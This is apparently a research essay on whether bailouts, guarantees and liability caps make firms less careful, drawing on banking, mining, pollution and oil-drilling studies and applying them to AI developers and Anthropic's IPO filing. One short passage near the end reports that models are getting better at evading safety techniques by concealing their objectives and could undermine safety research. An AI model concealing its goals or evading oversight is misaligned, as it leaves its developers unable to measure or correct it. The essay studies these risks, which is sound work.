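*Do Bank Bailouts Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?* (Berger, Roman and Sedunov, 2017) cites a later study of German banks, by Berger and three other colleagues in 2016, which found by contrast that banks took significantly less risk when they received capital support. The two findings are compatible, because a bank that takes more risk while it expects help may become more careful once it has needed that help.

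### When Germany withdrew a guarantee

German savings banks had an explicit state guarantee until July 2001, when it ended after a dispute over European subsidy rules. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compared the lending of 452 savings banks before and after the guarantee ended. If the guarantee had led the banks to take more risk, they should have lent more cautiously without it.

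Guaranteed banks did take more risk. In a 2010 working paper, Gropp and colleagues scored the financial health of about 88,000 business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. After the guarantee ended, the average borrower's score improved by 7.5 percent and the average loan shrank by 17 percent. Borrowers paid about 0.46 percentage points more interest, even though they were safer. The savings banks that had made the riskiest loans under the guarantee changed the most.

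Bond investors also reacted to the announcement. Gropp and colleagues ran an event study on 81 savings bank bonds, comparing the 12 weeks before the announcement with the 12 weeks after. The extra interest that investors demanded over government debt rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, but barely changed for other German banks. The rise was statistically significant but small, at €60,000 a year on €100 million of bonds.

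A recession in 2002 and 2003 is unlikely to explain the savings banks' move towards safer borrowers, because 877 other German banks became riskier over the same years. Gropp and colleagues could match each borrower only to a group of 5 to 12 savings banks. They had no borrower records for the other banks, so they compared the two sets on cruder measures such as the volatility of profits.

Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014) studied the same event in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* and found the opposite. The guarantee had also covered the Landesbanken, larger regional banks that lent to bigger companies and relied heavily on bonds for funding. The study examined 1,578 large loans to German firms between 1997 and 2008. After July 2001, the Landesbanken lent to riskier borrowers than other banks did and charged them between 0.27 and 0.66 percentage points less. Before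 then, neither difference was significant.

Fischer and colleagues attribute this to how the guarantee ended. The Landesbanken could keep issuing guaranteed debt until July 2005. Their charter value fell as soon as they knew that borrowing would become more expensive, so they had less to lose by failing. But their lenders were still protected for four more years and had no reason to start monitoring them. The Landesbanken facing the biggest cuts in their credit ratings took the most additional risk, which supports the explanation, though the sample included only eight banks. The Landesbanken also sold large amounts of guaranteed bonds before the deadline, and by 2006 seven of them together sponsored 8.4 percent of a worldwide market in short-term debt backed by mortgages and other loans.

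Studies disagree about whether the savings banks took more risk after 2001. Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, concluded that they did, because the Landesbanken passed on their higher funding costs and so reduced the savings banks' charter value. If so, the savings banks with the weakest Landesbanken should have increased their risk the most. But Gropp's team reports in a VoxEU column that those banks reduced their risk the most. One of these findings is wrong unless the two teams measured risk very differently.

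The German evidence therefore does not show that ending a guarantee always makes firms safer. The effect seems to depend on the order of events. If a government announced that it would stop supporting AI developers in four years, the value of their future business would fall immediately, and they might become less careful until the support ended.

### The effect on competitors

A guarantee can also change the behaviour of banks that do not have one. In *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2010) used 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in 30 rich countries. The rating agency Fitch rates how likely many banks are to receive outside support, and the researchers converted these ratings into probabilities of rescue, from 0 for support that nobody could rely on to 1 for an extremely high chance of support.

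They then calculated how much competition each bank faced from protected banks by multiplying each competitor's chance of rescue by its share of the country's bank assets and adding up the results. Suppose a country has three banks. The largest holds half the assets and is certain of rescue, the next holds 30 percent and has a 50 percent chance, and the smallest holds 20 percent and has no chance. The smallest bank scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the largest scores 0.15.

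Banks whose competitors had more state protection took significantly more risk. The protected banks themselves did not, except for state-owned ones. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel suggest that a protected bank's higher charter value can offset the weaker market discipline. But the protected bank can also use its cheaper funding to offer savers more and charge borrowers less, so its competitors must accept thinner margins. This lowers the competitors' charter value and gives them less reason to be careful. In a further test, the researchers traced the additional risk to these thinner margins.

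The evidence comes from a single year, so it cannot show what happened to any bank when a competitor gained protection. The researchers admit that they converted ratings into probabilities somewhat arbitrarily, and they assumed that no unrated private bank would be rescued.

The squeeze on competitors did not appear after the American rescues of 2008 and 2009. Koetter and Noth (2012), in *Did TARP Distort Competition Among Sound Unsupported Banks?*, found that the profit margins of unaided banks briefly widened. They saw no sign that these banks had lost customers to protected ones. But many banks had just failed or cut back, so competition may have been unusually weak.

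If the pattern did hold in AI, a bailout promised to one developer could make another less careful. In the first worked example, the developer's owners have $600 billion at stake and value a $2 billion set of tests at $3 billion. Suppose they expect no rescue, but a protected rival uses cheap capital to cut its prices and hire their researchers, and their company's value falls to $350 billion. The tests are now worth $1.75 billion to them, which is less than the tests cost, so they refuse to pay. An investigator who looked for moral hazard only at the protected company would miss this effect.

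Protection could also make an unprotected firm less careful if its rival is protected. In the invented figures for Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms could both hold back at a yearly hazard of 9 percent, but an even chance of rescue led them to race. If only one firm expected that chance of rescue, it would still race. The other would then race too, because holding back against a racing rival is worthwhile only when the hazard is above 10 percent.

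How far this applies depends on which developers are unprotected. If the US government backed all the leading American developers, competitive pressure would fall on smaller and foreign companies. They might build less dangerous models, or they might try to stay in business by releasing strong models with fewer safeguards.

### Safer ratios, riskier assets

In October 2008 the US government began offering capital to banks, and it eventually invested $205 billion through the main programme. Hundreds of banks applied, and officials turned some down. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) compares banks that got government backing with similar banks that applied but did not get it.

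The 2012 working paper by Duchin and Sosyura reports these changes at approved banks, relative to banks that officials had rejected:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Capital as a share of assets | Up 13.6% |
| Average interest on loans | Up 23.1% |
| Holdings of risky securities | Up 6.8% |
| Holdings of low-risk securities | Down 11.2% |
| Estimated risk of default | Up 21.4% |

Approved banks did not lend more overall, but they shifted toward riskier loans. They accepted more mortgage applicants whose loans were large for their incomes, and they made similar moves in corporate lending and in their investments. Meanwhile, their capital ratios, the measure that regulators watched most closely, improved. The ratios did not capture the added risk because they sort assets into broad classes and treat everything within a class alike. A $300,000 mortgage to a household earning $60,000 a year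 counts the same as one to a household earning $150,000, although the first is much riskier.

Because approval was not random, officials may have picked banks that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule this out by comparing banks in similar financial condition and by using banks' local ties to members of the House finance committees, connections that made approval more likely. The results held, but neither method can exclude every hidden difference between the banks.

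Expectations seem to have mattered more than money, because risk rose about as much at banks that were approved for capital but never received it as at banks that did receive it. Duchin and Sosyura suggest that banks and their investors took approval as a sign that the government would probably help again. A government stake or a large contract might send a similar signal about an AI developer, even if the money involved were small compared with the developer's value. A crucial difference is that the approved banks had just watched the government rescue firms like them, while AI developers have mostly heard refusals.

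Other research on American banks is mixed. Del Viva and colleagues, whose work Esade's *Risky business* summarises, studied a much longer period, from 1980 to 2014, and also found that bailouts encouraged risk-taking at the rescued institutions. Berger, Roman and Sedunov, however, found that government aid reduced the danger a bank posed to the financial system, mainly because the new capital could absorb losses. The improvement was greatest at larger and safer banks, did not last long and may later have reversed. Their measures could not detect a rise in expectations of rescue that affected every bank. The aid may have made banks less likely to collapse during the crisis while encouraging them to make riskier loans.

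Eufinger, Gorostiaga and Richter (2023), in *Concentrating on Bailouts*, studied the effect of expecting a rescue rather than receiving one. They followed 3,205 US banks from 1996 to 2016 and assumed that a bank's chance of rescue rose when a senator from its home state joined the Senate Banking Committee. Banks that gained a senator on the committee then lent more in the areas where they already had the most at stake, and banks that lost one did the reverse. If a property crash would ruin a bank anyway, making more property loans adds nothing to the bank's own losses, because its lenders or the state would bear the extra loss.

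These shifts were small. A new senator raised the share of a bank's lending in its largest categories by 0.23 percentage points, about 8 percent of the typical variation within a bank. A senator on that committee can pressure regulators as well as help arrange a rescue, so part of the effect might instead be a response to expected forbearance.

Rescues also changed how investors judged banks. *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations* (Hett and Schmidt, 2013) compared changes in banks' share prices with changes in the price of insurance against their default. A bailout usually protects lenders but not shareholders, so if investors expect one, the price of this insurance should respond less to a bank's risk. It responded less after the government helped to rescue Bear Stearns in March 2008, and almost stopped responding after Lehman Brothers failed that September. Investors did not conclude from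 Lehman's failure that the next bank would be allowed to fail too, probably because the panic that followed led to much larger rescues. Hett and Schmidt found no comparable change for companies outside finance. They measured prices, so their work does not show whether banks then took more risk.

### From credit risk to safety risk

Even the studies that find moral hazard do not suggest that banks became indifferent to failure. In Dam and Koetter's working paper, each additional percentage point in the expected chance of rescue raised the probability of distress by about 0.07 percentage points. A 20-point rise in the expected chance of rescue would therefore raise the average probability of distress from 8 percent to 9.4 percent, an increase of a little under a fifth.

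Suppose an AI developer had a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that did $1 trillion of harm, and expecting a rescue raised its risk in the same proportion as it did for small German banks. Its yearly chance of an accident would rise to about 1.2 percent, and the expected harm would grow by nearly $2 billion a year. No study shows that a developer would react this way, but an effect that is modest among those banks could still be very harmful where a single accident can do so much damage.

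Whether a guarantee affects risk-taking depends partly on the kind of protection it gives. Most of the earlier research that Eufinger and colleagues review links guarantees to more risk, but one study found no relation between deposit insurance and risk. Another, by Gropp and Vesala in 2004, found that explicit deposit insurance reduced risk. They argue that a written promise to protect some lenders can make it more believable that the state will not protect the rest. *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* argues on theoretical grounds that rescues are most likely to encourage care when contagion is a serious threat and the rescued owners gain little. An unwritten expectation that the state would preserve an AI developer's share value would have neither advantage, because no written promise would limit the protection and a rescue would benefit the owners.

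The effect of a guarantee also depends on whether anyone was already monitoring the firm's risks. Lenders charge more for credit risk, and a guarantee removes that pressure. When savings banks lost their guarantee, investors in their bonds asked for more interest within weeks. Lenders to AI developers probably exert little such pressure over safety, so the results about lenders are a poor guide to AI. The effects on competitors and on owners who expect to keep their shares could apply to AI more easily.

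The American finding that banks' ratios improved while their assets became riskier may be the most applicable to AI developers. The ratio that supervisors relied on failed to show the added risk, even though they had detailed accounts, decades of practice and a legal right to inspect. AI developers have no agreed measure of this kind. A safety framework names certain dangers and the tests for them, so a developer that expected protection could pass every test and still spend less on guarding against dangers the framework leaves out, or on the safety of models it uses only inside the company.

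Duchin and Sosyura could detect the banks' behaviour because they had records of individual mortgage applications, and because riskier borrowers pay more interest, which is visible in a bank's income. A developer that skips a test receives no such extra income. It releases its model a few weeks earlier, and outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped a test or worked faster.

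## Whether protected firms had more accidents

Economists have studied how protection affects physical safety by looking at deaths at work and oil well blowouts, which are hard to miss, whereas a skipped safety test may leave no trace. Research on Chinese companies concerns leniency by safety inspectors, so it bears on regulatory forbearance. Research on American polluters and Texas oil producers concerns how much of the damage a firm has to pay for, so it bears on capped losses. None of this research tests the effect of an expected bailout.

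### Political connections and deaths at work

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied all listed Chinese companies in mining, oil and gas, chemicals, metal smelting and construction between 2008 and 2013. Their data cover 1,332 deaths. They counted a company as politically connected if its chairman, its chief executive or one of their deputies had been mayor or vice-mayor of the company's home city, or had held a provincial or national post of at least that rank.

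Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is about one death every 14 months instead of one every four years. Connected companies were also larger and the state owned more of them, which explains part of the gap. After allowing for these differences, and for industry, province and year, Fisman and Wang's preferred estimate is that connected companies had two to three times the death rate of other companies.

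The gap remained at about 0.05 deaths per 1,000 employees a year in comparisons of the same company before and after connected executives came or went. A lasting feature of a company, such as an unusually dangerous mine, therefore can't explain it.

Connections seem to have kept inspectors away. Among companies that gained or lost a connection during the period, the press reported major safety violations in 4.6 percent of unconnected years without deaths and in no connected years without deaths, though there were so few cases that the difference could be chance. The evidence on pollution is firmer. Regulators fined these companies for pollution in 7 percent of their connected years and 17 percent of their unconnected years.

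Connected companies lost this protection when they had a fatal accident. In years with a death, reports of major violations were equally common at connected and unconnected companies. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, connected companies' shares fell by more than 8 percent relative to those of unconnected companies, whose shares hardly moved. The connected companies' higher profits disappeared the following year, and many of these companies lost their connected executive.

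The companies therefore had lenient regulation before an accident but no special protection after it. They still had more deaths than their competitors, despite the risk of losing 8 percent of their share value. One reason may be that the executives had less to lose than the shareholders. In 19 of the 26 cases where a company lost its connection in the year after a fatal accident, the executives moved to senior jobs at other firms.

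From 2005, some provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials who missed their safety targets. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study period, the death rate fell by 86 percent at connected companies and by 30 percent at others, which almost closed the gap. Some of this fall may be due to underreporting, because the rules also gave officials a reason to hide deaths. Connected companies received fewer pollution fines than other companies only in provinces with these rules, which suggests that they found another use for their influence. An AI developer that lost its influence over one kind of safety rule might likewise seek leniency on another.

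Fisman and Wang warn against drawing firm causal conclusions, because companies chose their executives. But the obvious alternative explanations do not fit well. Connected companies could probably hide deaths more easily, which would make the true gap larger than the recorded one. The gap also appears in accidents that killed three or more people, which are hard to hide. If former officials were bad managers, their companies should have been less profitable, but they were more profitable. If companies had hired former officials to limit the damage from accidents they saw coming, the share price should have fallen less after a death, but it fell more.

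These companies are a better example of moral hazard than the thrifts in the Dallas district, whose supervisors happened to resign, because a company that appoints a former mayor may well expect lenient treatment before it cuts back on safety. But it may also want help with licences or contracts, and the study could not measure what its managers expected.

### When a court limited parent companies' liability

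Under the US Superfund law, the owners and operators of a toxic site must pay to clean it up. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may try to make its parent company do so. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent was liable. In some regions, it was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In others, it was liable only if it had abused the subsidiary's separate legal status, for example to commit fraud.

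In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling protected parents in regions where liability had been stricter and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021) compared these regions in *The Limits of Limited Liability* and found that toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent where parents had gained protection.

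The increase over the five years after the ruling was in waste released into the ground, the main target of Superfund. In their 2020 working paper, Akey and Appel compared plants in different regions that belonged to the same parent, so a change in the parent's overall finances or management can't explain the result. Plants without a parent company gained nothing from the ruling and showed no increase.

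The affected plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their equipment and processes to prevent pollution, but they did not produce more. The extra pollution came mainly from the subsidiaries least able to pay for a clean-up. This fits Shavell's account of judgment-proof firms, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary runs out of money. The effect was also concentrated in companies whose executives earned more when the share price was more volatile. AI developers that pay their managers largely in stock options might respond to a liability cap in the same way.

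This is stronger causal evidence than the Chinese study, because one court ruling changed parents' liability for thousands of plants at once. But most of the emissions were routine waste, not accidents, and the plants reported the amounts themselves. A separate law still regulated waste at working sites, so parents lost only part of their reason to be careful. Akey and Appel also note that the Environmental Protection Agency may have become less willing to pursue subsidiaries close to insolvency once it could no longer hold their parents liable. If so, this forbearance may have caused some of the increase.

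Another ruling, the 2008 *Apex Oil* decision, increased liability by making it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up costs through bankruptcy, which left their lenders with more to lose. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), lenders then charged the affected companies more, and the affected companies that were close to bankruptcy polluted less. Lenders to AI data centres may have little interest in how a developer tests its models, but they would have more if they could lose money because of an accident.

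### When Texas made oil producers post bonds

In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every oil and gas producer to post a bond to cover environmental damage if the producer went out of business. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to study what happens when firms can no longer avoid such costs through bankruptcy.

Many Texas producers had been close to judgment-proof. More than 5,000 firms were producing oil or gas in 2001, most with revenues below $1 million, while a blowout (an uncontrolled release from a well) could cost tens of millions. Texas failed to collect 68 percent of the fines it imposed on producers in 2001 and 2002, usually because the firm had closed and had no assets, according to a review cited in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015).

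Nearly all producers bought their bonds from an insurer. A firm with up to ten wells could cover them all with a bond of $25,000. Insurers typically charged between 1 and 2.5 percent of that amount a year, but could charge more than 10 to 15 percent if a firm had weak finances or a poor safety record. A safe firm paying 2 percent would spend $500 a year, and a risky one paying 15 percent would spend $3,750.

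The online appendix to Boomhower's 2019 paper reports these changes after the law:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of firms leaving the industry in the first year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Wells left unplugged by departing firms, per site | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per site | Down 25% |
| Blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

The rule's effect on departures is the most certain. Firms had to comply at their next annual licence renewal, on a date set by the state, so Boomhower could compare firms that renewed just before the rule took effect with those that renewed just after. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 percent left in 2002, up from 17 percent the year before, while the share among the largest fifth stayed at 7 percent.

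The fall in blowouts is less certain because the estimate is based on comparing the whole state before and after the law. Boomhower estimated a fall of 51 percent when he used neighbouring Louisiana to allow for wider changes in the industry. He could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the small producers that the law affected most.

Accidents may have fallen because riskier firms left the industry, rather than because each firm took more care. The firms that left tended to have worse environmental records, and most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better records. If insurers could not see how careful a firm was, the bond would have worked mainly by driving risky firms out. This would still have made the industry safer, but in the worked examples the effect comes from the same owners deciding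 to pay for a precaution.

The bonds were also far too small to cover the damage, paying for only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021). Even a modest expense apparently changed the behaviour of firms that had expected to pay almost nothing.

Firms can also avoid clean-up costs by selling their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue American wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms, and that wells which changed hands were less likely to be plugged. An AI developer facing a similar rule might hand its riskiest work to a poorly funded partner, much as the parent companies LoPucki describes use subsidiaries.

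The Texas results probably exaggerate how much limited liability affects the largest AI developers, though small AI companies are more like the Texas producers. A producer with $1 million in assets that causes a $20 million blowout pays for 5 percent of the damage. The owners in the first worked example, with $600 billion at stake, would pay for 60 percent of a $1,000 billion catastrophe and for all of any accident costing less than $600 billion.

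### Who paid for *Deepwater Horizon*

Trout noted that the US government seems to have recovered most of what it spent on the oil spill that followed the *Deepwater Horizon* rig's explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, and official figures support this. *Oil Spills* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that a 1990 law made the responsible companies liable up to certain limits, and a public fund covered costs they did not pay. The fund could also pay for the immediate response, and the government could then seek repayment.

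By November 2010 the Deepwater Horizon clean-up had cost the federal government $581 million, and BP, the main company responsible, had repaid $518 million, or 89 percent, according to The Washington Post's *BP pays $518 million for oil-spill cleanup* (2010). By the end of May 2011 the federal total had passed $626 million. Government Executive's *Government rapidly depleting Deepwater Horizon cleanup fund, GAO finds* (2011) reports that BP had by then repaid more than $700 million, though this included money for state governments.

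BP's own costs were much larger. By April 2015 the company had spent more than $14 billion on the clean-up and paid another $15 billion or more to governments, businesses and individuals, including the repayments (Congressional Research Service, 2015).

The government's help was therefore closer to a short-term loan than a gift, so there was little scope for charity hazard. But the repayments do not show what BP expected before the spill. A company might hope for more generous treatment and be disappointed, and one spill can't show how often that happens.

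The government recovered its money because BP was rich and the law already allowed it to ask for repayment. It could not have recovered as much from a small Texas producer, or from an AI developer after a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. But a state does not have to recover everything to preserve the owners' incentive to test. In the first worked example, the state paid victims $700 billion, which spared the owners $300 billion of losses. If it recovered that $300 billion from the developer, the owners would have as much reason to test as they would without state help, although the public would still lose $400 billion.

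### From frequent harms to rare ones

Fisman and Wang could detect a higher death rate because at least one worker died in 199 of the 1,475 company-years they studied. AI catastrophes, like nuclear accidents on the scale of Three Mile Island, are too rare for this method. Suppose ten developers operate for ten years, and state protection doubles each one's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 to 2 percent. There would still be a 13 percent chance of no catastrophes, while without the protection there would be a 26 percent chance of two or more. Counting catastrophes would therefore provide very little evidence about whether protection had made developers less careful.

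Carelessness is also harder to correct when accidents are rare. The connected Chinese companies lost their protection after a fatal accident, and Texas insurers could charge a firm more if it had a bad record. Neither correction works without accidents, so the effect of lenient regulation might last longer in AI than it did in China.

When a miner dies, the employer is known and there is usually a family who will ask what happened, whereas the victims of an engineered pandemic might never learn which model, if any, had helped to make the pathogen. If developers already doubt that anyone could prove such a case against them, a legal cap on their liability would change their behaviour less than the *Bestfoods* ruling changed that of American polluters.

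Enforcing China's safety rules also seems to have saved lives. Fisman and Wang blame China's bad safety record mainly on weak enforcement, not on a lack of rules, and deaths fell after officials' promotions came to depend on safety. Enforcing early AI rules may do less good.

Connected companies in China had two to three times as many deaths per worker, while the *Bestfoods* ruling raised pollution in the United States by less than a tenth. These figures do not prove that forbearance is more dangerous than capped liability, because they measure different harms in different countries and the Chinese companies chose their own executives. In Texas, where many firms had almost nothing to lose, blowouts fell by half or more after the state made it harder to escape the costs. The effect of a liability cap seems to depend on how much of the damage the firm would have paid for without it. A leading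 AI developer would pay for a large share of the damage in most accidents and a small share only in the very worst.

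## Whether investors and partners restrain catastrophic risk

A leading AI developer would have to pay for most of the damage from an ordinary accident, so its shareholders, suppliers and customers might press it to be careful even if no regulator did. For that to work, they must stand to lose money in an accident, see the danger in advance, and have some power over the decision to test or release a model. Depositors at an uninsured bank nearly meet all three conditions, because they could lose their savings, can read the bank's accounts and can withdraw their money. The people who fund and supply AI developers fall much further short. If they would exert little pressure anyway, the expectation of a rescue could not reduce that pressure by much.

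### What shareholders stand to lose

The owners in the first worked example refused a $4 billion precaution worth $5 billion to society because of limited liability. Many large investors also hold shares in a developer's rivals, which changes how much an accident would cost them.

Suppose a fund owns 10 percent of the developer in that example, a stake worth $60 billion. The fund bears $200 million of the $2 billion cost of testing, which lowers the probability of a ruinous accident by 0.5 percentage points.

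| The fund's holdings | Its loss in an accident | Value of the tests to the fund | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This developer only | $60 billion | $300 million | Yes |
| 10% of every developer; rivals gain $300 billion from the accident | $30 billion | $150 million | No |
| 10% of every developer; rivals lose $300 billion | $90 billion | $450 million | Yes |

In the second row, rivals take over the ruined company's customers and the fund recovers half of its loss through its other shares, so its incentives are the same as if the state had saved half its equity. In the third row, the accident discredits the whole industry, so the fund has more reason to want the tests than an investor who owns only one developer.

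Owning the rivals can also make a fund more patient. If half of the $2 billion cost is business lost to rivals during testing, the fund gets back half of its $200 million share. The tests then cost it $100 million, and it would support them in every row. Investors in chipmakers are less likely to be patient, because chipmakers sell to every developer in a race and earn more when all of them hurry.

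### Reputation after harm to outsiders

A company that cheats its customers can expect to lose them, but the victims of an AI catastrophe might never have bought anything from the developer, so they could not respond by taking their business elsewhere.

Evidence on pollution fits this reasoning. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) studied listed companies that had broken environmental law. Their market value fell by about as much as they had to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, with little sign that investors also marked them down for damaged reputation.

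If AI investors behave in the same way, a cap on liability or a regulator's decision not to impose a fine would also reduce the fall in a developer's share price after an accident. Market discipline would then be weakest where the law was lenient. The Chinese companies that Fisman and Wang studied fit this pattern, since fatal accidents lowered share prices only at companies that had official favour to lose.

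An accident can still cost a company its reputation if it frightens the public about a whole technology. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Regulators stopped issuing licences for a time and then demanded costly changes at other plants. (Utilities had already been cancelling reactors because of rising costs and slower growth in demand, so the accident explains only part of the industry's decline.)

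Anthropic sees a similar risk in AI. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

A shared reputation gives competitors a reason to restrain one another. If five developers were worth $600 billion each, and an accident at one would ruin it and halve the value of the other four, the tests in the worked example would be worth $3 billion to that developer's shareholders and $6 billion to its rivals' shareholders. The rivals would gain enough to pay even for the $4 billion precaution that the developer refuses.

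To act on an interest in preventing catastrophe, investors and partners would need to be able to inspect the developer and have some influence over its decisions. American nuclear operators set up this kind of oversight of one another within a year of the Three Mile Island accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose engineers inspect its members' plants. But electric utilities mostly served separate areas and had few secrets from one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival company could learn a lot about their next model.

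### How far share prices fall

Event studies offer a way to measure how much investors punish a company for a failure. A researcher first estimates how the company's shares usually move with the market, and then calculates the abnormal return,

*A* = *R* − (*a* + *bM*),

where *R* is the return on the company's shares around the event, *M* is the market's return, and *a* and *b* describe the usual relationship. If a share normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market (with *a* equal to zero), and it falls by 3 percent on a day when the market falls by 1 percent, the abnormal return is −1.8 percent.

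Most of this research concerns cyber incidents, which resemble AI failures in that a company's weak safeguards can hurt other people. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied listed companies from 2012 to 2022 for *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*. The average abnormal return was −0.89 percent, which was highly statistically significant.

That calculation treats each incident as separate evidence, but companies that suffer cyberattacks tend to be alike, so their shares often move together for reasons unrelated to the attacks. Prices also become more volatile around an attack. After Maréchal and colleagues corrected for both problems, the average loss was no longer statistically significant. Losses remained significant for data breaches, averaging 1.3 percent, or about $1.9 billion, and for incidents at healthcare companies, averaging 5.2 percent.

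*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examined 776 incidents at US companies over the same years and reached a different conclusion. The average company lost $309 million in market value on the day of the news and twice that over three days. Losses were larger after severe attacks, after a company's first attack, and when major news outlets covered the story. Both studies found that prices fell on average, but they differ on whether the fall was distinguishable from chance.

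Even if accidents reliably caused a loss of this size, it would justify little spending on preventing rare ones. A fall of 1.3 percent would cost the shareholders of a $600 billion developer $7.8 billion. Tests would be worth $2 billion to them only if they lowered the chance of such a fall by about 26 percentage points. Tests could plausibly do that for a failure that would otherwise happen every year or two, but not for one with a 1 percent chance. The tests in the worked example lower the risk by half a percentage point, so the accident would have to cost shareholders at least $400 billion to justify them.

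Fewer studies examine AI failures themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that share prices reacted less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Investors may have already discounted the shares to allow for the risk. But this discount gives a company a reason to be more careful only if greater care would shrink it, which requires investors to be able to tell careful companies from careless ones.

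### What investors can see

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must disclose their material risks, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Such disclosure can improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings.

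Their own study tests whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI systems later cause. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. On samples of 100, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human's. The researchers had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

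In half of these cases, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67 percent of system failures, in which an AI system made errors, broke down or came under attack. They did so for only 2 percent of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power.

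Chance does not explain this difference. Companies had warned of 1 percent of social system harms in advance, compared with 29 percent in data where the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A person who loses money through a faulty system can sue, but nobody has a similar claim when the public loses access to reliable news, because nobody owns that access. The fraud cases fit this explanation. Companies failed to disclose the risk type in 42 percent of cases involving fraud, scams and manipulation, and the law largely shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. But the study did not measure what each incident cost the company, so it cannot rule out that companies hid some risks that mattered to their investors.

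The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, however, the share has stayed at 96 percent since the start of 2024. The category of cyberattacks and weapons, which is closest to the catastrophes that worry AI researchers, is among the better disclosed.

But even a very general disclosure could count. Almost half of the valid matches were based on a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole, from which an investor would learn little about how carefully the company tests its models. After an incident, companies revised their warnings to reflect it in only 23 of the 1,901 cases, and reported the incident itself in 33.

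The study also leaves out private companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, but it was not in the sample because it did not have to file with the SEC.

Anthropic's IPO filing is the fullest account of risk that a frontier developer has given its investors. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that highly autonomous systems could cause large-scale harm without anyone directing them.

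Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to detect danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could undermine that work. The models have become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how closely their goals match its own.

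Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's IPO filing is. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about risks to people other than investors. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, argues in a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly, treats misaligned models as an ordinary business problem and plays down the danger considerably.

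An investor who believed every word would still know only that a catastrophe was possible. To reward Anthropic for being careful, she would also need to know how likely a catastrophe was and how much the company's precautions reduced that likelihood. If Anthropic itself may become less able to measure this, its shareholders are unlikely to measure it any better.

### Who can overrule the founders

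Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public; the founders also hold some | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including directors the trust does not choose | No |
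| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Ordinary shareholders will therefore almost never be able to change the result of a vote. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, so two of the investors best able to judge an AI model cannot vote. The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company.

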